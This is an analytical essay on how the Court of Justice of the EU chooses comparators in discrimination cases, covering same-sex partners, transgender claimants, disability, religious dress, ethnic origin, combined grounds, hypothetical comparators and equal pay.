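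The Court had a chance to be more specific in Jürgen Römer's case. Römer worked for the city of Hamburg from 1950 to 1990, lived with his partner from 1969, and registered their partnership in October 2001. Hamburg calculated supplementary pensions from a notional net salary, deducting much less tax for married pensioners than for most others. According to *Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Große Kammer)* (European Court of Justice, 2011) (C-147/08), Römer's pension was €615.88 a month in September 2001 and would have been €302.11 higher if the city had treated him as married.

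Hamburg cited the German constitution's special protection of marriage and the family, and said the advantage offset the extra financial burdens of people who had founded a family or could have done so. This purpose doesn't fit the law's terms very well, because pensioners entitled to child benefit got the lower deduction whether or not they were married. The marriage condition therefore made a difference only to couples who weren't receiving child benefit.

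*ECJ rules on discrimination of people in civil partnerships*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute, reports that the Court required a specific and concrete comparison in light of the benefit. The Court therefore set aside Hamburg's wider comparison between marriage and life partnership as institutions. For a retirement pension, the relevant feature was the partners' duty to support each other, which German law imposed on life partners as well as spouses. The Hamburg labour court still had to make the final finding, but the Court of Justice had left it little to decide.

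In *Hay* (C-267/12, 2013), the Court itself decided whether the situations were comparable. Frédéric Hay worked for a French bank whose collective agreement gave employees extra leave and a bonus when they married. In 2007 he entered into a civil solidarity pact (PACS) with another man, and the bank refused him both. A PACS was further from marriage than a German life partnership, particularly in its rules on property, inheritance and parenthood. Opposite-sex couples could also enter into a PACS, so the bank could point to heterosexual employees with a PACS who got no bonus either.

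The Court compared Hay with an employee who married. Each had committed to a shared life and mutual support with a partner, and a PACS was the only legal status that France then offered to same-sex couples. A heterosexual employee with a PACS could have married and collected the bonus, but Hay couldn't, so the Court found direct discrimination.

Tobler and Waaldijk's main conclusion from *Maruko* is that states must treat married and same-sex couples the same if national law already puts them in a comparable situation. A country that gives same-sex couples most of the duties of marriage may therefore have to give them the pensions as well. Oddly, it is less likely to have to if it doesn't recognise those couples at all, because a claimant there has no legal duties to point to.

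### David Parris and the missing years

The outcome of *Parris* (C-443/15, 2016) depended on when Irish law recognised civil partnerships. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, had lived with his partner for more than 30 years. His pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered into a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and he and his partner became civil partners in the UK in 2009, but Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until January 2011.

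Parris needed a comparator who was a heterosexual colleague of the same age and could have married in time. The Court instead compared civil partners with spouses and noted that the scheme's rule excluded both if they formalised their relationship after 60. As in *Grant*, it chose a comparator who fared as badly as the claimant, and found no direct discrimination.

The Court rejected the indirect discrimination claim, though it looked stronger because no gay member born before 1951 could have met the condition in Ireland. It attributed Parris's difficulty to the state of Irish law when he turned 60. Member states were free to decide whether and when to recognise same-sex couples, and the directive did not affect national law on marital status. The Court also rejected the age claim, because the directive lets occupational pension schemes set age limits for entitlement to certain benefits.

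The Irish court had also asked about age and sexual orientation in combination. Younger gay members could still register a partnership in time, and older heterosexual members had always been free to marry, so only members who were both older and gay could never have qualified. The Court held that combining two grounds does not create a new category of discrimination if neither ground is established on its own. Advocate General Kokott had advised the Court to find for Parris.

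### Gender recognition

In *KB v National Health Service Pensions Agency* (C-117/01, 2004), the Court considered who was able to meet a marriage condition. K.B. was a nurse in the British health service, and her partner R was a transgender man. Her pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension only to a husband. English law still classed R as a woman, so the two could not marry.

The Court of Justice accepted that a pension scheme may reserve survivor's pensions for spouses. K.B. would therefore have lost if the Court had compared her with other unmarried employees, because the scheme denied all of them a survivor's pension. Instead, the Court considered the couple's capacity to marry and compared them with a heterosexual couple in which neither partner had changed gender. In *Goodwin* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights had held that the UK violated transgender people's right to marry.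 The Court of Justice ruled that EU law on equal pay in principle precluded legislation that violated this right and so kept a couple from qualifying for a pension.

That human rights judgment best reconciles *K.B.* with *Parris*. Both claimants faced a condition the law had made impossible for them to meet. In *K.B.* the obstacle already violated human rights law, while in *Parris* the Court treated it as a choice Ireland was entitled to make.

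The choice between a male and a female comparator became decisive in *Richards* (C-423/04, 2006). Women could draw the British state pension at 60 and men at 65. Sarah Richards, a transgender woman, applied at 60, and the authorities refused because they still regarded her as a man. The government proposed comparing her with a cisgender man, as in *P v S*. He would also have had to wait until 65, so there would have been no discrimination. The Court followed Advocate General Jacobs's advice, compared her with a cisgender woman, and found discrimination.

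van Kessel objects that the Court switched comparators without giving clear reasons. The criticism of its reasoning is fair, but the two results are easier to reconcile than the switch suggests. P's employer would presumably have kept on a cisgender woman as well as a cisgender man, so either comparator would have exposed the discrimination, and the Court had no need to choose between them. Richards's case did require a choice. By comparing her with other women, the Court protected her right to be treated as a member of her new gender, which goes further than protecting someone from dismissal for leaving the old one.

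*MB* (C-451/16, 2018) concerned the same pension. MB, also a transgender woman, had married a woman in 1974 and had gender reassignment surgery in 1995. From 2005 British law allowed people to obtain a certificate recognising their new gender, but a married applicant first had to have the marriage annulled, because same-sex couples could not yet marry. MB and her wife wanted to stay married. The authorities refused MB a pension at 60 because she did not have the certificate.

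The UK argued that a married person who has changed gender isn't comparable to a married person who hasn't, since only the first would end up in a same-sex marriage. The Court said that avoiding such marriages was the purpose of the annulment condition, and it assessed comparability by the purpose of the pension instead. The pension protected people in old age on the basis of the contributions they had paid, whether or not they were married. MB had paid contributions like anyone else, so she was comparable to a married woman who had not changed gender. The Court therefore held that refusing her the pension was direct sex discrimination.

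According to van Kessel, it was arbitrary to call marital status irrelevant and then choose a married comparator. This criticism seems mistaken. Marriage had no bearing on the right to a pension, but the UK had made it an obstacle only for people who had changed gender. Comparing MB with another married person shows this difference because it holds marriage constant. *MB* is the clearest of the three judgments, as van Kessel also acknowledges, because the Court discussed the possible comparators and explained its choice.

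### What explains the movement

Changes in legislation explain much of this shift. *Discrimination based on sexual orientation is not covered by the equal pay* (European Court of Justice, 1998), the press release on *Grant*, records the Court's remark that the Treaty of Amsterdam would soon allow the Council to prohibit discrimination based on sexual orientation. The Council did so in 2000. National law changed too, and from 2005 Germany gave life partners the same survivor's pensions as spouses under its statutory scheme. A pleading in *Maruko*, published in German by the Austrian gay rights group RK Lambda, called it almost certain that the Court would now decide *Grant* the other way.

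New legislation wasn't enough by itself, and the change of test also mattered. In 2008 the laws of the 27 member states on same-sex couples still varied widely, so if the Court had again looked to the views prevailing across the whole EU, Maruko might well have lost even with the directive on his side. Conversely, the test in *Römer* would have helped D in 2001, because Swedish law already gave registered partners most of the duties of spouses. The test may have changed partly because the measures being challenged were different. D's allowance came from EU rules for staff from every member state, whereas Maruko and Römer were challenging German pension rules, for which German law was the natural point of reference.

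A third explanation is that the Court changed its view of what equality law is for. Xenidis (2021), in *The polysemy of anti-discrimination law*, examines the Court's decisions on Directive 2000/78 between 2016 and early 2021. She argues that the Court gives the directive three functions:

- Under the socialisation function, the directive removes barriers that keep people from taking part in working life. The Court then tends to interpret its scope and concepts broadly.
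- Under the integrity function, the Court uses the constitutional status of non-discrimination to protect the legal framework as a whole, which can take equality law beyond the directive's own limits.
- Under the calibration function, the Court puts fundamental rights at the centre and changes the standard of review, in ways that clash with its approach elsewhere.

Xenidis warns that these functions compete and may in time create unequal levels of protection under a single directive. She writes that the choice of comparator depends on the function, and that in claims about sexual orientation the implicit standard is usually the position of heterosexual people. *Hay* fits that description because the Court compared Hay's treatment with what a heterosexual employee could obtain by marrying.

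One of her examples, *E.B.* (C-258/17, 2019), contrasts with *Parris*. An Austrian public employee was still affected by a disciplinary penalty from the 1970s for an attempted sexual offence against two minors. He argued that the penalty would have been much lighter if the offence had not been a same-sex one. The Court did not reopen the original decision, but it required the national court to review the penalty's effects from December 2003, when the deadline for implementing the directive had passed. Parris was also still affected by an older law that treated gay people worse, but the Court did not give him the same help, even though a survivor's pension is a benefit of employment and the socialisation function would therefore seem to favour him too.

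The explanation based on functions therefore describes the Court's expansive judgments better than it predicts when the next one will come. The cases also don't show a steady change of outlook. In *P v S* the Court spoke of a transgender person's dignity and freedom, but two years later, in *Grant*, it rejected a claim over benefits for a same-sex partner. Legislation and the change of test explain most of the change in the Court's treatment of couples. For transgender claimants, the most important event was probably the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Goodwin*.

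### What a careful lawyer could have forecast

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues argued that shifts in the Court's baseline are hard to predict. These nine judgments allow a rough test of that claim. The table lists what a lawyer could have known just before each judgment, though anyone who grades forecasts based on that information today also knows the results.

| Case | What the law then suggested | Outcome for the claimant | Could a lawyer have forecast it? |
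|---|---|---|---|
| *Grant* (1998) | *P v S* and the Advocate General favoured her | Lost | No |
| *D* (2001) | *Grant* left the matter to the legislature | Lost | Probably |
| *K.B.* (2004) | *P v S* and *Goodwin* helped, *D* did not | Won in principle | Partly |
| *Richards* (2006) | *K.B.* and *Goodwin* favoured her | Won | Yes |
| *Maruko* (2008) | The directive helped, *D* did not | Won, subject to the national court | Partly |
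| *Römer* (2011) | *Maruko* was very close | Won, subject to the national court | Yes |
| *Hay* (2013) | *Römer* was close | Won | Yes |
| *Parris* (2016) | *K.B.*, *Hay* and the Advocate General helped, national freedom over marital status did not | Lost | No |
| *MB* (2018) | *Richards* was close | Won | Probably |

The forecasts are most accurate where a claimant could rely on a recent judgment about nearly the same benefit or legal status. In *The Court of Justice of the European Union*, a statement on *Römer*, the campaign group ILGA-Europe predicted consequences in France two years before *Hay*, although it was thinking of survivor's pensions. Forecasts are least accurate when a case raises something new, such as a same-sex partner in *Grant* or a missed deadline in *Parris*. Even *MB* divided the UK Supreme Court, so it referred the question.

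The results were also easier to predict than the Court's reasons. Many lawyers would have expected Maruko to get his pension, but the Advocate General thought the discrimination was indirect, and the Court treated it as direct. A pension scheme that relied on his view would have prepared the wrong defence. Similarly, a lawyer who used *P v S* to predict *Richards* would have expected the correct result but chosen the wrong comparator.

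Lawyers also had few judgments on sexual orientation to learn from. Xenidis counts 117 claims under Directive 2000/78 up to February 2021, of which about 7%, or roughly eight, concerned it, while 62% concerned age. With so few cases, a single unexpected result such as *Parris* can leave lawyers unsure how far the earlier judgments still apply.

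## Which group the comparator is drawn from

Lisa Grant and David Parris both lost their discrimination claims after the Court compared them with people who were treated as badly as they were. A claim on any protected ground can fail in this way, and the outcome often depends on whether the comparator shares the claimant's protected characteristic.

Nozizwe Dube's *A typology of comparators and comparisons in EU equality law* (2025) distinguishes intercategorical comparators, who lack the claimant's protected characteristic, from intracategorical comparators, who share it. For a disabled worker, the first would be a colleague without a disability and the second a colleague who is also disabled. The same treatment may be direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or no discrimination, depending on which comparator a court accepts.

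### Disabled workers compared with each other

VL was a psychologist at a hospital in Kraków from 2011 to 2016. According to the Court of Justice (CJEU) press release *Judgment in Case C-16/19* (CJEU, 2021), she gave the hospital a certificate of her disability in December 2011. In 2013 the hospital offered a monthly allowance to workers who submitted such a certificate from then on. Buckley (2025) explains in *Disability discrimination in the EU* that the hospital wanted more certified workers to reduce its payments into a state disability fund. VL did not receive the allowance because the hospital already had her certificate.

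In *VL* (C-16/19, 2021), the Court allowed a worker with a disability who was refused an allowance to compare herself with a disabled colleague who received it after handing in a certificate in 2014. Colleagues without a disability didn't get the allowance either, so VL would have had no claim if she could compare herself only with them. Directive 2000/78 forbids treating someone worse than "another" person on grounds of disability, and its wording doesn't require that the other person have no disability.

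VL still had to show that disability was the reason for the difference, and the hospital had distinguished between workers by when they submitted their certificates. But only disabled workers can get a certificate, and those who had already submitted one could no longer meet the condition. The Court left the Polish court to decide whether the condition was inextricably linked to disability, which would make the discrimination direct. If it was not, the discrimination could still be indirect. Workers with visible disabilities, or who need adjustments to do their jobs, may have had to submit certificates early, while workers with hidden conditions could wait until the hospital offered money.

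The ruling also makes selective hiring harder. Suppose a firm reserves ten posts for disabled workers, fills them all with people who have mild hearing loss, and rejects an equally qualified applicant with schizophrenia. Nobody without a disability got a post, so the applicant has no actual intercategorical comparator, and the firm can cite its ten disabled employees as evidence that it doesn't discriminate. Buckley calls this practice cream skimming. It would most harm people with stigmatised conditions and people who need more extensive adjustments. Since *VL*, the applicant can use the successful candidates as comparators.

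Such a claim may still be hard to prove. The applicant may not know what conditions the successful candidates have, and Buckley expects hidden, undeclared and multiple disabilities to make it difficult to tell who belongs to which group.

### Headscarves and neutral dress

In *Achbita* (C-157/15, 2017), the security company G4S had dismissed a Muslim employee because she kept wearing a headscarf at work, despite its ban on visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The Court found no direct discrimination, since the ban required everyone to dress neutrally and there was no evidence that G4S had treated her differently from anyone else. The ban might be indirect discrimination, but G4S could justify it by its wish to appear neutral to customers, if it pursued the policy consistently and applied the ban only to staff who dealt with them. *The Headscarf Debate Returns to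 Luxembourg* (Zuther, 2021) reports that commentators roundly criticised this judgment and another from the same day for weakening protection against religious discrimination at work.

The Court compared the employee with the whole workforce. It could also have compared her with non-religious colleagues, or with believers whose faith does not require them to wear anything visible. People in both groups can usually obey the ban without giving anything up.

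| Comparator for a woman in a headscarf | What the comparator must give up | Result under the case law |
|---|---|---|
| All employees, if the employer bans every visible sign | Any visible sign of belief | No direct discrimination |
| A non-religious employee, under the same ban | Usually nothing | Indirect discrimination, unless the employer justifies the ban |
| A believer whose faith asks for no visible sign, under the same ban | Usually nothing | Indirect discrimination, unless the employer justifies the ban |
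| A believer with a small cross, if the employer bans only large signs | Nothing | Possibly direct discrimination |

In *IX v WABE eV and MH Müller Handels GmbH v MJ* (CJEU, 2021) (C-804/18 and C-341/19), the Court decided two German cases involving different kinds of ban. IX was a special needs carer for WABE, which runs day care centres. While she was on parental leave, WABE told its staff not to show their beliefs in front of children or parents. She returned in a headscarf in June 2018, and WABE suspended her. It also made another employee take off a cross. MJ was a cashier at the drugstore chain Müller, which banned only "conspicuous, large-sized" signs of belief. Germany's Federal Labour Court compared her with agnostics, who less often express their beliefs through clothing or jewellery, and considered the discrimination indirect.

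The Court treated WABE's ban as it had treated G4S's. It reasoned that every person may have a religion or belief, so a ban on all signs does not rest on a criterion inextricably linked to religion. The "particular inconvenience" to employees with a religious duty to cover their heads did not make the discrimination direct, but it was relevant to indirect discrimination because in practice the ban affected almost only Muslim women who wore headscarves.

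Müller's narrower ban carried more legal risk. It let a colleague keep wearing a small cross, so it treated some believers better than others, and the Court said that this might be direct discrimination, which a policy of neutrality cannot justify. An employer in Müller's position can therefore reduce its legal risk by banning small crosses too. The Christian colleague could then no longer wear the cross, and the cashier would be no better off.

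The definitions give the Court's approach some support, since a ban on all signs formally treats everyone alike and its unequal effects are then a matter of indirect discrimination. But the Court also accepts that religion includes showing one's faith in public, so a ban on headscarves prohibits part of the religion of a woman who believes she must cover her hair.

The approach is also hard to reconcile with *Hay*. The French bank offered its marriage bonus to every employee who married, but the Court also considered who could meet that condition. Hay could not marry his partner, whereas IX could take off her headscarf, though only by breaking what she regarded as a religious duty. Whether having to break such a duty is similar enough to being unable to comply is a value judgement, which the Court didn't explain in much detail.

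### Six comparators from Brussels

A Brussels labour court tried to reopen the question in *L.F. v SCRL* (CJEU, 2022) (C-344/20). In 2018 L.F. applied to a social housing company for a six-week unpaid internship. The managers thought well of her application, but she refused to take off her headscarf. She offered to wear another kind of head covering, and they refused because the company did not allow caps or hats either. The Brussels court thought that comparability was for national judges to assess on the facts. It asked about six possible comparators:

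- a worker with no religion or other beliefs, and so no need for a sign
- a worker with philosophical or political beliefs but less need, or none, to display them
- a worker with the same or another religion but less need, or none, to display it
- a worker who expresses other beliefs, such as artistic or sporting ones, through clothing
- a worker who expresses religious, philosophical or political beliefs in words
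- a worker with the same beliefs who expresses them by wearing a beard

The Court did not go through the list. It repeated that a ban on all signs is not direct discrimination if the employer applies it to everyone, and noted that nobody had accused the company of treating L.F. differently from other workers who showed their beliefs. It also refused to let Belgium treat religion and philosophical belief as separate grounds, because this would create "subgroups of workers". Yet it said that religious workers may in principle compare themselves with people of other beliefs or other religions. This does little to help them challenge a general ban, since the Court had already ruled out direct discrimination.

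Two comparators on the list could still matter in practice. The company's rule forbade showing religious beliefs "in any way", so if the company let a Muslim man keep a religious beard, it was not applying the rule to everyone. A colleague in a football shirt might also be a useful comparator. The Court remarked that the directive does not protect sporting or artistic beliefs, but that does not settle whether someone who holds them can be a comparator. In the shop example, the customer who got in at 17.45 was a comparator even though he or she didn't need protection from discrimination.

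In *Religious discrimination and workplace clothing policies*, the barrister Laurene Veale considers the finding on direct discrimination consistent with the Court's earlier cases but unsatisfactory, because the Court does not directly acknowledge how such policies exclude people.

### Sharpston's criticism

Eleanor Sharpston was the Advocate General in the two German cases until she left office in 2020. In 2021 she published the opinion she would have given, *Shadow Opinion of former Advocate-General Sharpston*. She was worried about a "black hole" between direct and indirect discrimination. The Court allows very few justifications for direct discrimination. But if it accepts an employer's justification for indirect discrimination too easily, a well-advised employer can discriminate on purpose by drafting a neutrally worded rule.

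She illustrates this with a fire service that wants fit recruits. If it makes only candidates over 40 prove their fitness, it discriminates directly on grounds of age. If it adds a clause allowing it to test any younger candidate whose fitness it doubts, the discrimination becomes indirect at most. The service could then set a test that no one over 40 would pass, and only close scrutiny of the test would reveal this.

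Sharpston suggested widening the definition of direct discrimination to cover any criterion that an employer knows, or ought to know, will inevitably put members of a protected group in a worse position. She described such a criterion as having "false neutrality" because it predictably denies jobs to identifiable minorities.

Sharpston's definition would close the gap, but it would also remove the general defence of justification from many rules. For example, a laboratory that bans loose head coverings near open flames knows that the ban will affect women in headscarves, so it would have to rely on the narrow exception for occupational requirements. Sharpston accepted that the Court might not be ready for her proposal, in which case she wanted courts to examine justifications for indirect discrimination much more strictly.

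In *WABE*, the CJEU kept the narrow definition of direct discrimination but said that an employer's mere wish to appear neutral does not justify a ban on visible signs of belief at work. The employer must prove a genuine need for the ban, taking into account what would happen without it and what customers may legitimately want, which can include parents' wishes about their children's upbringing.

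Public employers have more freedom than private ones to restrict religious dress. In *Commune d'Ans* (C-148/22, 2023), a Belgian municipality prohibited a head of office from wearing a headscarf, although she rarely dealt with the public. According to ERA's training slides, the municipality then changed its terms of employment to require "exclusive neutrality" from all its staff. The Court accepted that such a rule could have a legitimate aim. According to Law & Religion UK's *Headscarves at the ECJ again* (2023), the municipality still had to pursue that aim consistently and limit the ban to what was strictly necessary. *Religious Discrimination, headscarves and the CJEU* (Vickers, 2024) contrasts this ruling with the private-sector cases, where the Court had indicated that bans would probably be justified only in public-facing roles.

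The sequence of events in *Commune d'Ans* affects who can be a comparator. A ban addressed to one employee does not bind her colleagues, so she can compare herself with any of them who is free to wear a sign of belief. Once the employer extends the ban to all staff, on the Court's approach, she can no longer use those colleagues to show direct discrimination.

### Neighbours and other neighbourhoods

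In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), everyone in the mostly Roma district had an electricity meter out of reach, so comparing a Roma resident with a neighbour who wasn't Roma would have shown no difference in treatment. The Court instead compared the district's residents with the company's customers elsewhere in the town, whose meters were much lower. Sharpston notes that the discrimination was direct if ethnic origin had determined the decision to put the meters so high. Evidence that the company had acted on ethnic stereotypes or prejudices would support that finding.

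In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina was buying a car with his partner, who was born in Denmark. The lender asked only him for extra proof of identity. His partner was a very good comparator, but he lost because the Court did not think the disadvantaged people formed an ethnic group. The requirement applied to everyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, who have many different ethnic origins.

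The Court required the disadvantage to fall on people of a particular ethnic origin. The definition in Directive 2000/43 refers only to persons "of a racial or ethnic origin", and ERA's slides add "particular" in brackets before "racial" when quoting it. Oddly, the requirement means that a rule may not be open to challenge if it burdens dozens of ethnic minorities instead of one.

In December 2025 the Court returned to the question in a case about Danish public housing (C-417/23). Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (CJEU, 2025), describes the law. An estate with problems such as high unemployment or crime becomes a "transformation area" if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than 50% of its residents for five years. The law used to call these estates "hard ghetto areas". Their owners must reduce the share of public family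 housing to 40% by 2030 (ERA, 2025). They can do this by selling homes, demolishing them or converting them for young people, and some tenants lose their leases as a result.

Western countries include the EU states, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. Someone born in Denmark can count as a non-Western descendant if neither parent was a Danish national born in Denmark.

Suppose two estates have the same levels of unemployment, crime, education and income. The law classes 55% of the residents of one estate as non-Western, and 45% of the residents of the other. On the 55% estate, a tenant of Danish descent and a tenant of Lebanese descent both risk losing their homes, so comparing them shows no difference in treatment. Comparing either of them with a tenant on the 45% estate shows a clear difference.

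The Court compared residents of different estates. Under the ruling, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025) reproduces it, the law discriminates directly if the legislature based it on the ethnic origin of most of the areas' residents and it treats "all the inhabitants" worse than residents of comparable areas below the threshold. A greater risk of losing one's lease can count as worse treatment. As in *CHEZ*, the comparison includes residents who do not belong to the ethnic groups concerned.

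The Court compares two estates that have similar social and economic conditions and differ only in their share of immigrants. This leaves little room for Denmark to argue that the estates are not comparable because a law meant to promote integration has a reason to treat areas with more immigrants differently. The Court made the same comparison when it discussed justification for indirect discrimination. It told the Danish court to ask whether the law pursues social cohesion consistently if it does not apply to areas that differ only in who lives there.

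The Court kept its holding in *Jyske Finans* that nationality or country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin. But it added that a criterion may cover several ethnic origins and still be directly linked to ethnic origin, and that the disadvantage in an indirect claim need not fall on a single ethnic group. The Court presents the point about disadvantage as existing law, though that point is hard to reconcile with what it required in 2017. A customer like the one in *Jyske Finans* would probably no longer have to identify one particular ethnic group, but he would still have to show that the lender used birthplace as a stand-in for ethnic origin or that its rule disadvantaged certain ethnic groups more than others.

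Advocate General Ćapeta had found direct discrimination, as EU Law Analysis (2026) reports, while the Court left that question to the High Court of Eastern Denmark. Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* reports that Ćapeta, like the Court, compared the areas above the threshold with "vulnerable" areas below it. The Advocate General and the Court therefore agreed on the comparator but disagreed on whether the link to ethnic origin was clear enough for the Court to decide the question itself.

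### When two grounds combine

IX argued that WABE's ban also affected her as a woman, and that it had a greater effect on women from migrant backgrounds. The Court considered only religion because Directive 2000/78 does not cover sex and the German court had not asked about any other EU law. In *Commune d'Ans* the Court again declined to consider whether the ban was indirect sex discrimination, as Vickers notes. Sharpston warned that women like IX may suffer "triple discrimination", on grounds of religion, sex and ethnic origin.

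A comparator helps to isolate the effect of one characteristic by holding the others constant. That makes it hard to use for someone who is worse off because of two characteristics together. For example, an employer might never promote Muslim women but promote equally qualified people from every other group.

| | Muslim | Not Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Not promoted | Promoted |
| Man | Promoted | Promoted |

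An employer that promotes non-Muslim women and Muslim men, but not Muslim women, can answer a Muslim woman's sex discrimination claim by pointing to the women it promoted and her religious discrimination claim by pointing to the Muslim men. Each answer seems to refute one claim, although the employer has discriminated against her.

Using two comparators solves this problem. The claimant, a Muslim woman, can compare herself with a Muslim man, who differs from her only in sex, and a non-Muslim woman, who differs from her only in religion. Both were promoted and she was not, so sex and religion each made a difference, whoever else the employer promoted. This argument doesn't rely on a combined ground, so it should be consistent with *Parris*, in which the Court refused to create one where neither ground was established on its own.

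Two comparators are less useful when changing one characteristic also changes the other. Sharpston points out that the religious requirement of modest dress behind the headscarf is addressed to women. If a court imagines IX as a Muslim man, it changes her sex but also removes her duty to wear a headscarf. The court could imagine that the man has another religious duty, such as wearing a beard, but the result would then depend on whether WABE's ban covered beards.

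Extra comparators also don't help if the Court looks only at whether a rule applies to everyone. The Brussels court offered six comparators in L.F.'s case, including believers, non-believers and a bearded man of her own faith, and the Court answered without examining them one by one. Several comparators are therefore most useful for challenging individual decisions, such as promotions, where the employer's reason is in dispute. A claimant challenging a general dress code needs the Court to consider the burden the rule places on each person, however many comparators she has.

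Comparators become harder to find with each ground added to a claim. Three characteristics that a person either has or lacks divide a workforce into eight groups. In a workforce of 40, the groups average five people each, few of whom are likely to do the claimant's job.

On pay, the EU legislature has gone further than the Court in *Parris*. The 2023 directive on equal pay expressly covers discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground. According to its recitals, courts should be able to consider that combination when they choose a comparator. An underpaid Muslim woman could then compare herself with a non-Muslim man doing the same work, without separating the effect of her sex from that of her religion.

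Buckley thinks *VL* might also support broader recognition of such claims, because the Court accepted that disabled people can be disadvantaged in different ways. She notes that the Court did not explore whether the combination of VL's disability and the date of her certificate had disadvantaged her. Dube doubts that either kind of comparator is adequate, because both take the claimant out of the context that produced the disadvantage, and she prefers an analysis without comparators.

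## When no real comparator can be found

An underpaid Muslim woman can compare herself with a non-Muslim man only if her employer has one doing similar work. Many claimants have no such colleague. A care home may employ only women, and a small firm may have just one translator. Such claimants may still be able to use a predecessor or a hypothetical comparator, but the two require different evidence.

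### Colleagues and predecessors

A current colleague is usually the easiest comparator to use, because the employer has records of what both people do and earn. The two jobs need not match exactly. In *Murphy* (157/86, 1988), Irish women who dismantled, cleaned and reassembled telephones earned less than a male stores labourer. An equality officer found that their work was worth more than his and rejected the claim, because the law required equal pay only for work of equal value. The Court of Justice held that the women could still use him as a comparator.

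Courts compare each element of pay separately. Suppose a man earns €2,000 a month with no travel allowance, and a woman doing the same job earns €1,900 and a €150 allowance. She gets more in total, but she can still claim the missing €100 of basic salary. The Court reasoned in *Barber* (C-262/88, 1990), quoted in the European Commission's *Equal Pay* (2019), that judges would find it hard to review pay if they had to compare whole packages.

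The leading case on predecessors is *Macarthys v Smith* (129/79, 1980). Wendy Smith managed a stockroom for £50 a week. Her male predecessor, who had left about four months before she started, had earned £60. The English Court of Appeal read the British statute as allowing comparisons only with men employed at the same time. The Court of Justice said that "equal work" in the Treaty depends on the nature of the work, so it does not matter whether the two people did it at the same time.

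The employer may still show that something other than sex explains the difference in pay. If a firm's sales had collapsed between the two appointments and it had cut the starting pay of every new recruit, the predecessor's £60 would be weak evidence of sex discrimination. Such explanations become easier to find as the time between the two appointments grows.

Smith also argued that a woman could claim what a "hypothetical male worker" would have earned, even if no man had ever done the job. The Court rejected this because it thought such claims would require comparative studies of entire industries, for which legislatures would first have to set the criteria. A claimant relying on the Treaty alone had to point to work that someone of the other sex had done in the same establishment or service. The hypothetical comparator therefore entered EU law through legislation, with the words "would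 be treated" in the directives of 2000 and later ones on sex equality.

### Evidence for a hypothetical comparator

When no real comparator can be found, a court has to infer how the respondent would have treated a hypothetical one from what the respondent did, wrote or said on other occasions.

Suppose no customer from the majority group came to the shop late on the day the staff turned the claimant away. Till receipts might show sales at 17.55 on other evenings, or the staff handbook might require employees to admit customers until closing time. The customers on those other evenings may be poor comparators, since different staff were on duty and the shop may have been quieter, but the receipts are still good evidence of how the staff would have treated a majority customer that evening.

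British claimants use colleagues in a similar way. *Direct discrimination claims* (Bowen, 2025) describes a council employee who complained about a disciplinary investigation and relied on a hypothetical comparator. She also named two heads of service who she believed had been or would have been treated differently. A tribunal can learn from such colleagues' cases how the employer usually behaves, even if the colleagues differ too much from the claimant to be comparators.

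A respondent's own words may supply the comparison. ERA tells judges that a statement alone can count as treatment, sometimes without an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008), a director of a Belgian firm that installed garage doors said publicly that he would not hire immigrants, because customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant had come forward. The Court found direct discrimination in recruitment, since the statement was likely to deter people from applying. It didn't need a successful applicant for comparison, because the director had already said he would treat the two groups differently.

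Claimants can also create a real comparator through situation testing. For example, a customer from the majority group goes to the same shop as the claimant at the same time the next evening, dressed like the claimant and with the same shopping list. French criminal law has expressly recognised such tests since 2006.

Sometimes a comparator exists but the claimant can't find out who they are. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a German company twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin for the same post and did not tell her whether it had hired anyone else or on what basis. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court may take a refusal to disclose any information into account when deciding whether there is a presumption of discrimination.

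In the British case *Shamoon* (2003), Lord Nicholls pointed out that a tribunal often can't decide how the employer would have treated a hypothetical comparator until it has decided why the employer treated the claimant as it did. If the employer investigated her because of her misconduct, it would have investigated the comparator too, but if it did so because of her ethnic origin, it wouldn't have. The comparison then only restates what the tribunal has already found. Making the comparison does still require the tribunal to say which of the claimant's circumstances the comparator shares, and the other side can challenge that choice.

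A hypothetical comparator matters most when all the actual workers are treated badly. Moerk, in ERA training slides, uses the phrase "equality in misery" for an employer who mistreats everyone equally and so doesn't discriminate. Suppose a farm houses 30 seasonal workers in unheated containers, and all of them belong to the same ethnic minority. If only actual workers counted as comparators, the farm could argue that it treated everyone equally badly. With a hypothetical comparator, the workers can compare their housing with what the farm would have given pickers from the majority. An old advertisement offering students heated rooms might be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination.

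### Equal pay and the single source

Equal pay claimants often know of men who do work of equal value but for a different employer. In *Lawrence* (C-320/00, 2002), women cleaned schools and prepared school meals for North Yorkshire County Council. The council had rated their jobs as equal in value to men's jobs such as gardening and refuse collection. It then contracted out the women's work to private companies, which paid them less for the same work in the same schools. The women compared themselves with the men who still worked for the council.

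The Court found nothing in the Treaty's wording that limited comparisons to people with the same employer. But it rejected the comparison because the council set the men's wages and the companies set the women's, so the difference in pay did not come from a single source, such as an employer, a collective agreement or a statute.

*Allonby* (C-256/01, 2004) applied the same rule to agency work. A college ended the contracts of its part-time lecturers and took them back through an agency as self-employed workers. Debra Allonby earned less as a result and wanted to compare herself with a male lecturer whom the college still employed. The Court rejected the comparison, although the college's fee to the agency influenced what the agency paid her.

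Allonby's pension claim had better prospects. The difference in treatment came from national legislation, which restricted the teachers' pension scheme to people with a contract of employment. The Court held that she needed no individual male comparator for this claim and could use statistics to show that the condition excluded a much higher proportion of women than men.

The Court explained the single-source rule in *Tesco* (C-624/19, 2021), in which supermarket staff compared themselves with workers in the company's distribution centres. It said that if pay comes from different sources, there is "no entity which is responsible for the inequality" and which could put it right (quoted in Vandenberg, *Valuing Care, Closing the Gap*, 2025). Tesco ran both the shops and the centres, so the staff could make their comparison.

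This is a sensible rule about who should pay, since a cleaning company can't be expected to answer for a council's wage policy. Vandenberg objects that it lets employers avoid the cost of equal pay by subcontracting. In *Lawrence*, the women lost their comparators because the council contracted out the work, although neither the work nor its value had changed. It's hard to see why the council should have had no responsibility for that.

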